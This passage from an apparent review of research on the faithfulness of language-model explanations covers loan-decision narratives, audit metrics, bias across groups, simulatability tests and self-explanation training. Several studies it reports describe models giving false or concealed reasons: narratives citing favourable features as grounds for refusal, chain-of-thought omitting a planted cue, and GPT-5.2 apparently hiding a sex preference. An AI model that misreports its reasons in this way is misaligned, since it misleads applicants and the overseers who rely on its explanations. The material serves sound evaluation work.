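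The researchers also tried two automatic checks that do not use the attribution table, and neither worked well. The first was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "exercise is healthy", and when the researchers edited 47 reasonable statements to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But when narratives were written from reversed attributions, perplexity fell for two of the four language models and showed no clear change for the other two, probably because the narratives justified the false signs plausibly. The second check compared each narrative with a human-written one about the same case. With reversed attributions, similarity fell by only about 0.01, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

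### Comparing the prose with the table

The audit that did work is the comparison that He and Martens later built into their correction loop. A language model, the extractor, lists each feature's value, direction and rank without seeing the attributions, and ordinary code checks the list against the table. For each of these three quantities, the accuracy of a narrative is

accuracy = (1 / |E|) × Σ 1[xⱼ = xⱼ*]

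Here the sum runs over E, the set of features for which the narrative gives that quantity. The narrative's version is xⱼ and the table's is xⱼ*, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The results are called value accuracy, sign accuracy and rank accuracy.

Anything the narrative leaves out counts as missing, not as an error. This is sensible for values, since a readable letter need not quote every number, but it lets a narrative score 100% on sign accuracy by giving one direction correctly and omitting the rest. The earlier Phi-2 narrative about the $92,000 loan named four features and gave the right direction only for renting, so its sign accuracy is 25%. Leaving out the loan amount, the main driver of the score, does not lower that figure. An audit therefore has to measure coverage separately, as the share of the main features that the narrative mentions.

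A low rank accuracy can also reflect a small error. A narrative that swaps the first and second of three features scores 33%, because two of the three positions are wrong, although a reader might hardly notice the swap.

The audit can be only as accurate as its extractor. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o found errors in all 60 narratives that the researchers had generated from shuffled attributions. This was an easy test, because shuffling usually misplaces several features at once. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves, and GPT-4o flagged eight. One was a false alarm, but the other seven did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, which suggests that people also make errors when they write these narratives.

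Van den Bulck and colleagues used Grok 4.20 for extraction, because its maker had produced none of the models they were auditing, and checked 100 of its extractions by hand. Of these, 94 were completely right, and the other six contained three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability. With about three directions to extract per narrative, one wrong direction in 100 narratives is an error rate of roughly one in 300, which is far too low to affect the results for weak language models. It could account for perhaps a quarter of the few direction errors recorded for the best model, though a rate based on a single mistake is very uncertain.

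### Five language models and 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues audited narratives about 400 people, 100 from each of four datasets, whose random forest predictions fell on the unfavorable side of a threshold. The German Credit applicants were refused loans. For the other three datasets, the researchers added hypothetical decisions based on the predictions. Saudi employees who seemed likely to leave their jobs were denied a promotion, Portuguese school students at risk of failing had to take remedial classes, and American applicants who seemed likely to fail the bar exam were rejected by a law school.

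Five language models each received the person's profile, the probability, the threshold and the three largest SHAP attributions with their signs, and wrote up to 250 words addressed to that person. The table gives the average accuracy over all four datasets. The last column gives sign accuracy on German Credit, the dataset where sign accuracy was lowest on average.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German Credit |
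|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

All five models nearly always copied the predicted probability correctly, and most of their rank errors (82%) listed the right three features in the wrong order. They differed more in whether they gave the correct direction of a feature's effect, with sign accuracy ranging from 71% to 99%. An accuracy of 71% is poor, because the prompt included the correct sign and guessing would get about half right. The two most expensive models did best. None of the five is among the strongest models now available, and newer ones may well do better.

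In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. GPT-4o mini and Ministral did this with more than half of all favourable features, and Claude with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood" and found two ways it comes about.

The narrating model's prior associations sometimes override the attribution, as in the 2024 experiment, but here the attributions are real. In German Credit, three favourable entries sound unfavourable: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a "critical" credit history. They account for 43% of the direction errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. The dataset's unreliable labels may explain some of these errors. If "critical" actually marks reliable borrowers,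 the scoring model learned a real pattern that the narrating model got wrong because the label was misleading.

In other cases, nothing in the prompt supports the decision, so the model invents a reason. For a third of the students, the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing, but the model was prompted to explain why the student had to take remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral sometimes described favourable features as risks. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

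The prompt's design probably contributed to this. The threshold for remedial classes was only a 10% probability of failing, so a student's risk could be well below average, with every main attribution negative, and still exceed the threshold. As with the borderline loan applicants discussed earlier, using students just under the threshold as the baseline would have given the model a true explanation to write.

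On the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini went further and replaced some employees' values with the most common value among people who had received a favourable decision, then based its explanation on the replacement. It told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

### Why women received more false reasons than men

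An error that has nothing to do with a person's sex can still affect women more often than men. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the reasoning that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In the sample, 53% of the women had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the narrative got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap by age was about as large, with 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones.

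To find the cause, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only one label in the prompt. When they presented the younger employees as older, accuracy stayed almost the same (32% instead of 34%) and was far lower than for employees who really were older. So the model was reacting to the short work history, not the age. The researchers give no such figures for sex, but the same explanation is very likely because the model made the mistake almost every time the value appeared.

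GPT-4o mini also tended to put the checking account first in its German Credit narratives, even when the attributions ranked another feature higher. The checking account was the most important feature for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so the main reason given was correct more often for men (90%) than for women (65%).

The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness. None were in narratives by Claude or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a gap to appear. The researchers could not explain six of the 19. They corrected for multiple tests only within small batches, so a few of those six may be due to chance. The work-experience result is much more secure, because the narratives show the mistake that produced it.

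### What narratives leave out, and their tone

The researchers treated sex, age, race and health as *protected attributes*. The scoring models never used them, and the prompt included this fact. In the main version of the experiment, the prompt still listed these attributes in the person's profile. The researchers withheld them in a second version and changed the value of one in a third.

All five models mentioned at least 91% of the top three features on every dataset. The groups differed in the rest of the text. Claude told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%, so the label itself caused the difference.

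The disclaimer was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without one. Non-white applicants therefore learned less about their own applications when the prompt disclosed their race. Their narratives mentioned 15% of these features when it did and 28% when it did not.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions included the false claim that health affected the outcome. Sign accuracy cannot detect this error because the scoring model never used health, so there is no attribution to compare the claim with.

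For tone, the researchers counted positive and negative words and computed

tone = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative),

which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys in the student data. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their figure to 0.36, so the label was again responsible. It is unclear whether a gap of this size matters. The word list comes from research on product reviews and counts "risk" as negative wherever it appears, and the study did not ask any readers whether they noticed a difference.

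Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but not the differences in faithfulness, which came from other facts in the profile. It made one of those differences worse. GPT-4o mini replaced the true value with an invented one in 20 of 38 cases when the attributes were withheld, compared with 6 when they were disclosed. Value accuracy for women fell from 96% to 84%. The researchers do not explain why.

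Only Claude and GPT-4.1, with the protected attributes withheld, showed no significant difference between groups on any measure, though samples of 100 can miss small differences. The small models in this study wrote the least faithful narratives, which is a drawback for lenders that run a small model on their own computers to keep applicants' data private.

### A strong credit model with a weak narrator

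Pratama and Tseng audited only one narrative, but they also measured the rest of the system that produced it. Their credit model combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network. It ranks 95.4% of pairs of loans correctly, compared with 94.0% for a single random forest, a small but statistically significant difference.

The combined model's gain nearly disappears when a threshold turns the scores into decisions. Among 6,517 test loans, of which 1,422 ended in default, the combined model missed 364 defaults and refused 40 good applicants, compared with 370 and 44 for the random forest. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, combining the five models reduces the total cost of errors by 1.7%. Both thresholds came from a formula that ignores these costs. The combined model's threshold was 0.36, far above the 0.09 that the cost rule gives for calibrated scores at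 this ratio. Pratama and Tseng conclude that setting the threshold by cost would probably help more than building a better model.

To explain a score, the system averages attributions from SHAP and LIME, on the theory that averaging cancels out each method's quirks. Eight features appear in the top ten of both methods, but two random lists of ten drawn from the 17 features would share about six. The two methods' rankings of the eight shared features are not clearly correlated (Kendall's τ = 0.43, p = 0.18). LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, is eleventh in SHAP's ranking. When two methods rank features this differently, their average is a third ranking that neither supports, and the "main reason" named in a narrative depends on which method the developer chose.

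The averaged attributions then went to Phi-2 with instructions of the kind other researchers recommend. The prompt listed the four largest attributions for the case, stated in words whether each increased or decreased the risk, and asked for two or three sentences without numbers. The software always picked the most probable next word, so the output would be the same every time. Phi-2 still reversed the direction of three attributions, left out the most influential feature, and attributed risk to the applicant's age, which was not among the four features in the prompt.

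Pratama and Tseng attribute the failure partly to a small model's strong associations with young borrowers and business ventures, which overrode the prompt. This fits the evidence from the larger audits much better than their other explanation, which is that the signs were unstable. Across 100 applicants, income raised the score for about half and lowered it for the rest. The explanation is doubtful because income should have different signs for different people, since some earn more than average and some less, and because the prompt gave the correct sign for this applicant.

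One unfaithful narrative is enough to show that careful prompting does not guarantee faithfulness, but not to estimate how often the system fails. Phi-2 is also a small model from 2023, with 2.7 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of Ministral 14B. Its failure is weak evidence of what a current large model would do with the same prompt.

### Choosing words for a probability

A narrative may give the right number and then describe it badly, for example by calling a 30% risk "very likely". Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine language models choose fitting words. They simulated 100 forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value between 0.05 and 0.95, with more scatter in some than in others. For each forecast, the model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally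 unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The prompts presented the forecasts as predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and deducted points for leaving some phrases unused. They call this calibration, although it does not involve observed frequencies. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the other eight models, most of them small, scored between 0.18 and 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to the meanings experts give them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. Putting the exact central value in the prompt did not help, so these models had trouble choosing the phrase rather than summarising the list.

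For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.37, but this result is much weaker evidence of a fault. Under the researchers' formula, a model that picked among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5, so the low scores must come largely from the deduction for unused phrases. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". That may have been reasonable, since even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and few people would call any of them "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the actual variance of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

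A developer can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to choose the phrase from a fixed table. Pratama and Tseng's system similarly labels each probability as high, moderate or low before passing it to Phi-2, which reported the label correctly. But the label is only as reliable as the score's calibration, which was poor in that system.

### Checks before anyone reads the narrative

Pratama and Tseng recommend that software check every narrative before a loan officer or applicant sees it:

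- Membership: every feature that the narrative names was among those in the prompt.
- Direction: each named feature raises or lowers the score as its attribution indicates.
- Coverage: the narrative names the feature with the largest attribution.

If a narrative fails any of these, the system discards it and fills in a fixed template. The Phi-2 narrative fails all three. A template for the same case might read: "The amount requested, $92,000, raised the estimated risk the most. Renting also raised it. The stated purpose of the loan lowered it slightly." Code copies each direction from the table, so the text can reverse one only if the code has a bug. The main reason not to use the template for everyone is that readers tend to prefer narratives. The system can also return the errors to the writer for another attempt, as in He and Martens's correction loop, and keep the template for cases that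 still fail.

How often a lender would need the template depends on which model writes the narratives. If every narrative gives three directions, GPT-4o mini's sign accuracy of 71% means that between 29% and 86% of its narratives contain at least one reversal, depending on whether the errors cluster in the same narratives. With Claude's 98.6%, the range is about 1% to 4%. A lender using GPT-4o mini would therefore send templates much of the time, and might do better to use only templates.

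Pratama and Tseng say the checks take almost no computation and don't need another language model. That is too optimistic for ordinary prose, because checking a phrase like "a limited financial cushion" requires recognizing that it refers to a checking account and counts against the applicant. The audits above used a language model for this step, and it sometimes made mistakes.

One alternative is to ask a second language model for an overall verdict. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open-weight models of 14 to 30 billion parameters, which wrote explanations and judged each other's work. The researchers labelled the explanations by hand and found that 59% to 78% were correct without any checking. The best writer, gpt-oss-20b, produced 940 explanations, of which 209 were faulty. Qwen3-30B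 accepted 27 of the faulty ones and rejected 18 of the good ones, so the share of faulty explanations among those that passed fell from 22% to under 4%. DeepSeek-R1-14B accepted 200 of the 209, which left the share at 22%, yet its verdicts were right 76% of the time because most of the explanations were good. The proportion of faulty narratives a checker catches is therefore a better basis for choosing one than its overall accuracy.

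Another approach is to have the language model state its claims in a form that code can read. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, applied this to a program that recommends credit cards. The model writes its explanation as a series of claims and lists the evidence, names and numbers that each one uses. Code compares these lists with the program's output in a few microseconds and removes any claim that doesn't match.

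The code does not check the prose, however. In a small study, all three human raters rejected one claim that the code had passed, because its text included a phrase that the model had not declared. The code can also be too strict, rejecting 2400.0 where the program had 2400.00, although the raters accepted such numbers. Before any correction, it rejected 80% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 48% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Many of the rejected claims had cited the wrong category of evidence and may have been true, and Gupta warns against treating the figures as rates of false statements. After one round of correction, a quarter of GPT-4o mini's explanations had no claims left. Gupta suggests using a template in such cases, but did not test whether the surviving claims were better than a template.

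Membership, direction and coverage checks and the correction loop also miss anything the narrative adds to the attributions. The German Credit letter, for example, told the applicant that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". The system could leave out this guess about what the balance means.

Wrong attributions are a more serious problem, because all these checks assume the table is correct. If SHAP used an unsuitable baseline or split credit misleadingly between correlated features, a narrative that repeats the result will pass. In the 2024 experiment, a narrative that followed the reversed attributions would have passed a direction check against the table in the prompt, and one that restored the true directions would have failed. To catch this kind of error, someone has to test the scoring model itself, for example by reducing the $92,000 loan and checking that the score falls.

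## Experiments on language models that explain their own scores

Software can check a narrative against the table of attributions in the prompt, but there is no such table when one language model produces both the answer and the explanation. Researchers test these self-explanations by changing the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and comparing the result with the explanation.

### Planted cues

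In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models mention a misleading cue that has influenced their answers. In one version, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the pattern.

Such a test works only if the model follows the cue. Suppose a cue changes 400 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it in 100 of those cases. Researchers can estimate that the model discloses the cue about 25% of the time when the cue changes its answer. If the same cue changes only eight of a newer model's answers, they have too few cases to estimate that rate. The newer model may still give false reasons for its ordinary answers, which the test does not examine.

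Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The problem also affects tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning, since better models make fewer mistakes. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

### Changing a feature and checking the explanation

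A counterfactual test changes an ordinary feature instead of planting a cue. Suppose a language model predicts that a 62-year-old patient has heart disease. A researcher lowers the age to 45, changes nothing else and asks again. If the answer changes, age mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that called age decisive was wrong. One that listed age among several factors may still be right, because age can raise the predicted risk without deciding the answer.

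Early versions of this test inserted a random word into a text and counted how often the word changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the word. An explanation that repeated the whole text would always pass. The count also ignored words that changed the probability without reversing the answer, such as one that raised the probability of fraud from 0.55 to 0.95.

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues instead measured how far each inserted word shifted the model's probabilities, recorded whether the explanation mentioned the word, and calculated the correlation between the two. The correlation is high if explanations tend to mention the words that matter most and near zero if they mention words regardless of their effect, so repeating the whole text no longer helps. This version suits numeric scores, because most changes in a score do not cross a threshold. However, it only checks whether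 the explanation mentions a feature. An explanation would still pass if it claimed that a new device lowered the fraud score when the device had raised it.

The choice of changes also matters. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change one thing at a time for missing the effects of combinations. Random words and edits written by a language model can produce cases that would never occur. When the researchers applied one earlier method to breast cancer records, it created medically inconsistent patients. If a case is too different from the original, predicting the model's answer can require information that the explanation did not need to include. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what weight it would give for the bill.

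### Predicting the answer to a similar case

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property called *simulatability*. They used seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 1,000 pairs per dataset.

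A language model answers a yes-or-no question about the first case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the second case, and predicts how the first model will answer the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model about the second case and check both predictions. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

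gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so they correct a net 30% of the errors. The same six-point rise from 0.50 would give a gain of 0.12. A gain of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they mislead the predictors more often than they help.

The researchers tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model had a positive overall gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In plain accuracy, the improvement was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes, and some models had zero or negative gains on particular datasets. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

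Even perfect explanations cannot bring the gain to 100% if a model answers inconsistently. The researchers asked two models the same questions many times and estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both models, so inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest must come from explanations that were incomplete or wrong, or from predictors that failed to use them well.

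Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
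| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The replacement explanations produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. Most of the benefit came from reasons a different model would also have given, probably because these models weigh such facts in similar ways. The remaining advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is small but statistically significant in all five families. Mayne and colleagues see this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of it may come from the models' access to their own hidden reasoning, but that can't explain the result for the Gemma models, which don't write hidden reasoning.

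The comparison also favored the model's own explanations, because the outside model had only answered the same question in the same way and had not seen how the first model decided other cases. An outside model shown a hundred of those decisions might well write more useful explanations than the model itself.

Some explanations misled all five predictors, in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases depending on the model and in about 6% to 9% for the commercial models. Some of these cases may be due to inconsistent answers, but in others the explanation is clearly false. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, although a reader who believed the stated principle would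 have predicted that it would continue straight ahead.

GPT-5.2 appears to have concealed a preference about sex, but the income results don't suggest that models generally hide such preferences. In that dataset, misleading explanations were about one and a half times as likely when the two people differed in education, and no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts.

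### What a correct prediction shows about the model

Being able to predict a model's answers is useful. A loan officer who knows how the model would treat a slightly different application is more likely to notice when it is about to make a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP attributions do not generally support such predictions, so it is encouraging that self-explanations help at all.

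However, correct predictions are weaker evidence about how the model works inside. One model might add up a patient's risk factors, while another compares the patient with similar cases from its training data. If both give the same answers, an explanation that lists the risk factors predicts both models' answers equally well but describes only the first model's method.

Using real cases also makes it harder to isolate a cause. Suppose a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason for its refusals. If a similar applicant has both a higher income and a better postcode, the false explanation correctly predicts an approval. Changing only the postcode would reveal the error, though it might create an applicant unlike any real one. An auditor could reasonably use real pairs to test how well the explanations predict ordinary decisions, and single changes to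 check a suspicion about one feature.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where every case matters. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so it is unclear whether the results apply to a model that is trying to hide something.

### Why correct answers can seem less faithful than wrong ones

A clinical study from September 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi), seems to give much worse results. The researchers gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam benchmark. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer.

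The average score was 0.233, so deleting a cited concept left the answer the same more than three quarters of the time. Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones, at 0.212 versus 0.398. All six models showed this pattern, though for the least accurate one the difference could be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues call the pattern the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

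A simpler explanation is that correct answers tend to have more support, and deletion tests give low scores when the evidence is redundant. If five symptoms all point to a heart attack, a good doctor will make the same diagnosis without any one of them, so an explanation that cited all five would score zero. The scores also rose with question difficulty, as one would expect if easy questions contain more clues than the model needs. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones.

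Another problem is that an uncertain model may change its answer whatever the researchers delete. OpenBioLLM changed its answer 28% of the time when a cited concept was deleted, but its answers also varied about 27% of the time across repeated runs of an unaltered question. Across all the models, less consistent answers tended to come with higher faithfulness scores (rank correlation −0.466 between consistency and faithfulness). A fairer test would subtract the rate at which answers change when nothing is deleted, or when an uncited detail is deleted.

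The study's worked example shows the difficulty. GPT-4o mini cited five concepts in the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and deleting three of them changed its answer, which gave a score of 0.60. But two of those three were DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's diagnosis, and hypoparathyroidism, a consequence of the syndrome. Neither appears in the researchers' summary of the patient's details, so it is unclear what they deleted. The model also changed its answer when they only rephrased the question.

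Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. A single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next, so the low overlap between models is less worrying than it seems. The comparison probably counts different wordings of the same concept as different concepts.

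In the heart attack case, an explanation that says five symptoms all point the same way would earn credit under the measure used by Mayne and colleagues, because it would help a predictor see that removing one symptom would not change the answer. The two measures can therefore give opposite results for the same explanation. In a preliminary test, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predictors more when the model stated higher confidence, whereas Bolla and colleagues found lower scores when answers were more consistent. These findings do not conflict, because Mayne and colleagues measured how informative an explanation is, while Bolla and colleagues measured how easily the answer changes.

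The clinical results still show that a doctor should not assume each cited symptom was necessary for the answer. Bolla and colleagues accept that their test measures how sensitive the output is, not how the model works inside. The test gives little reason to think that correct answers come with worse explanations.

### Comparing reported weights with actual weights

In the experiments so far, researchers did not know the models' true reasons, so they could not check the explanations against those reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide according to preferences the researchers had chosen at random, which gave them known reasons to compare the explanations with.

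Researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. These closely matched the characters' weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

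The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when making choices. The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before the training, the correlations were close to zero (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

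A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. It means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because estimating five weights from 50 choices is imprecise.

The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, so they had to rely on their own assumptions. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

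The test on new characters is less convincing as evidence of self-knowledge. Common sense probably shaped both the models' choices and their reports, so it could help explain any match between them. The training may also have taught the models to express common-sense guesses better as numbers. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. They suggest that training a model to prefer low ceilings might by itself make the model more likely to say that it prefers them.

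A lender could adapt this method by estimating the weight a language model gives each factor from its decisions on many applications, then comparing these estimates with the weights the model reports. If the two differed, the lender could use the estimates, because they are based on the model's actual decisions. This approach works best when the decisions resemble a weighted sum of the factors. The weights describe the model's general policy, so explaining one refusal would also require the applicant's own figures.

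### Training a model to explain its own computations

If researchers can measure what drives a model's answers, they can also train a model to report it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using the kind of planted cue that many newer models ignore. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They chose the questions so that removing the hint would change the answer about half the time. The model trained to explain had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

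Without training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, so it usually failed to detect the hint's influence. After training on examples with known results, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B reached 58.1% after the same training.

The researchers also replaced parts of Qwen3-8B's internal activity and trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effect on Qwen3-8B's output. For instance, they might run Qwen3-8B on a sentence about Paris but substitute some of the activity produced by a sentence about Rome. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the result correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B before this training.

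Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, but the results on hints may have a simpler explanation. To predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B can ignore the hint and answer the question. This works less well for Llama-3.1-8B, which would often give a different answer. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier research in which models predicted their own outputs.

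In a third task, models described what kind of text activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. The trained copy's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Models benefited from having internal activity similar to that of the model being explained, which the closely related Llama-3-8B also had.

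In all three tasks, the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which stayed fixed. A bank that used this method would therefore have one model to make decisions and another to explain the first, and would need to retrain the explainer whenever it changed the decision model. To test a single feature, removing it and rerunning the decision model would be simpler and would give the actual result instead of a prediction. A trained explainer is more useful when there are too many possible changes to test. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, users must still check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

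### Explaining before or after the verdict

When a language model grades text, reasons that it writes before the grade can influence it, though they need not.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared language-model judges that explained themselves before choosing the better of two answers with judges that gave only a verdict. They measured consistency, including whether a judge preferred the same answer when the order was reversed. On pairs that differed clearly in quality, removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On closely matched pairs, it made weaker judges less consistent (about 52% worse for Qwen3-30B), while some stronger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same or improved.

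This suggests that writing an explanation first often affects the verdict. The verdict may still not follow from the reasons given, since the extra text might help in other ways. The study did not test explanations written after the verdict, so it cannot show which order is better.

Feng and colleagues also found that reversals and similar inconsistencies within pairs fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, a rationale might accurately describe one decision but be a poor guide to how the judge will grade the next answer.

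*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the results when language models give a critique before their verdict, after it, or not at all. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. The comparison covers eight settings, which combine the two judges, the two subjects and two models that wrote the answers.

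Giving the verdict first was the most accurate option in five of the eight settings. It also made critique and verdict more consistent in seven of the eight, as judged by a larger language model that checked whether each critique supported its verdict. However, judges that gave the verdict first missed more of the criteria that an answer failed, although they recognised more of those it met. Accuracy was measured against reference labels from three other language models, not from people.

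Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts to train small models. The models trained with verdict-first judges had the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

A model that has already given a verdict tends to justify it, so the better match between critique and verdict is not evidence that the critique is faithful. A lender or school that chose the order of verdict and critique based only on this match could get reasons that fit the score well but had no part in producing it.

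Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique before its verdict, a mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. If they are right, such judges face a trade-off, because a critique must be able to change the verdict to be a real cause of it, which means a bad critique can make the verdict worse. The risk should be smaller with a stronger judge, and GPT-OSS-20B did benefit less from giving the verdict first than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did.

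True-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings. This may be because a critique that identifies a missing step clearly supports "not met", but could fit either a 5 or a 7. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight settings when the judge assessed all the criteria in one reply instead of one at a time, and the smaller judge also became more lenient. An organisation that wants reasons it can check may therefore do better to ask for a separate yes-or-no judgement on each criterion and let ordinary code add up the points.

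### When a judge names an error but barely deducts for it

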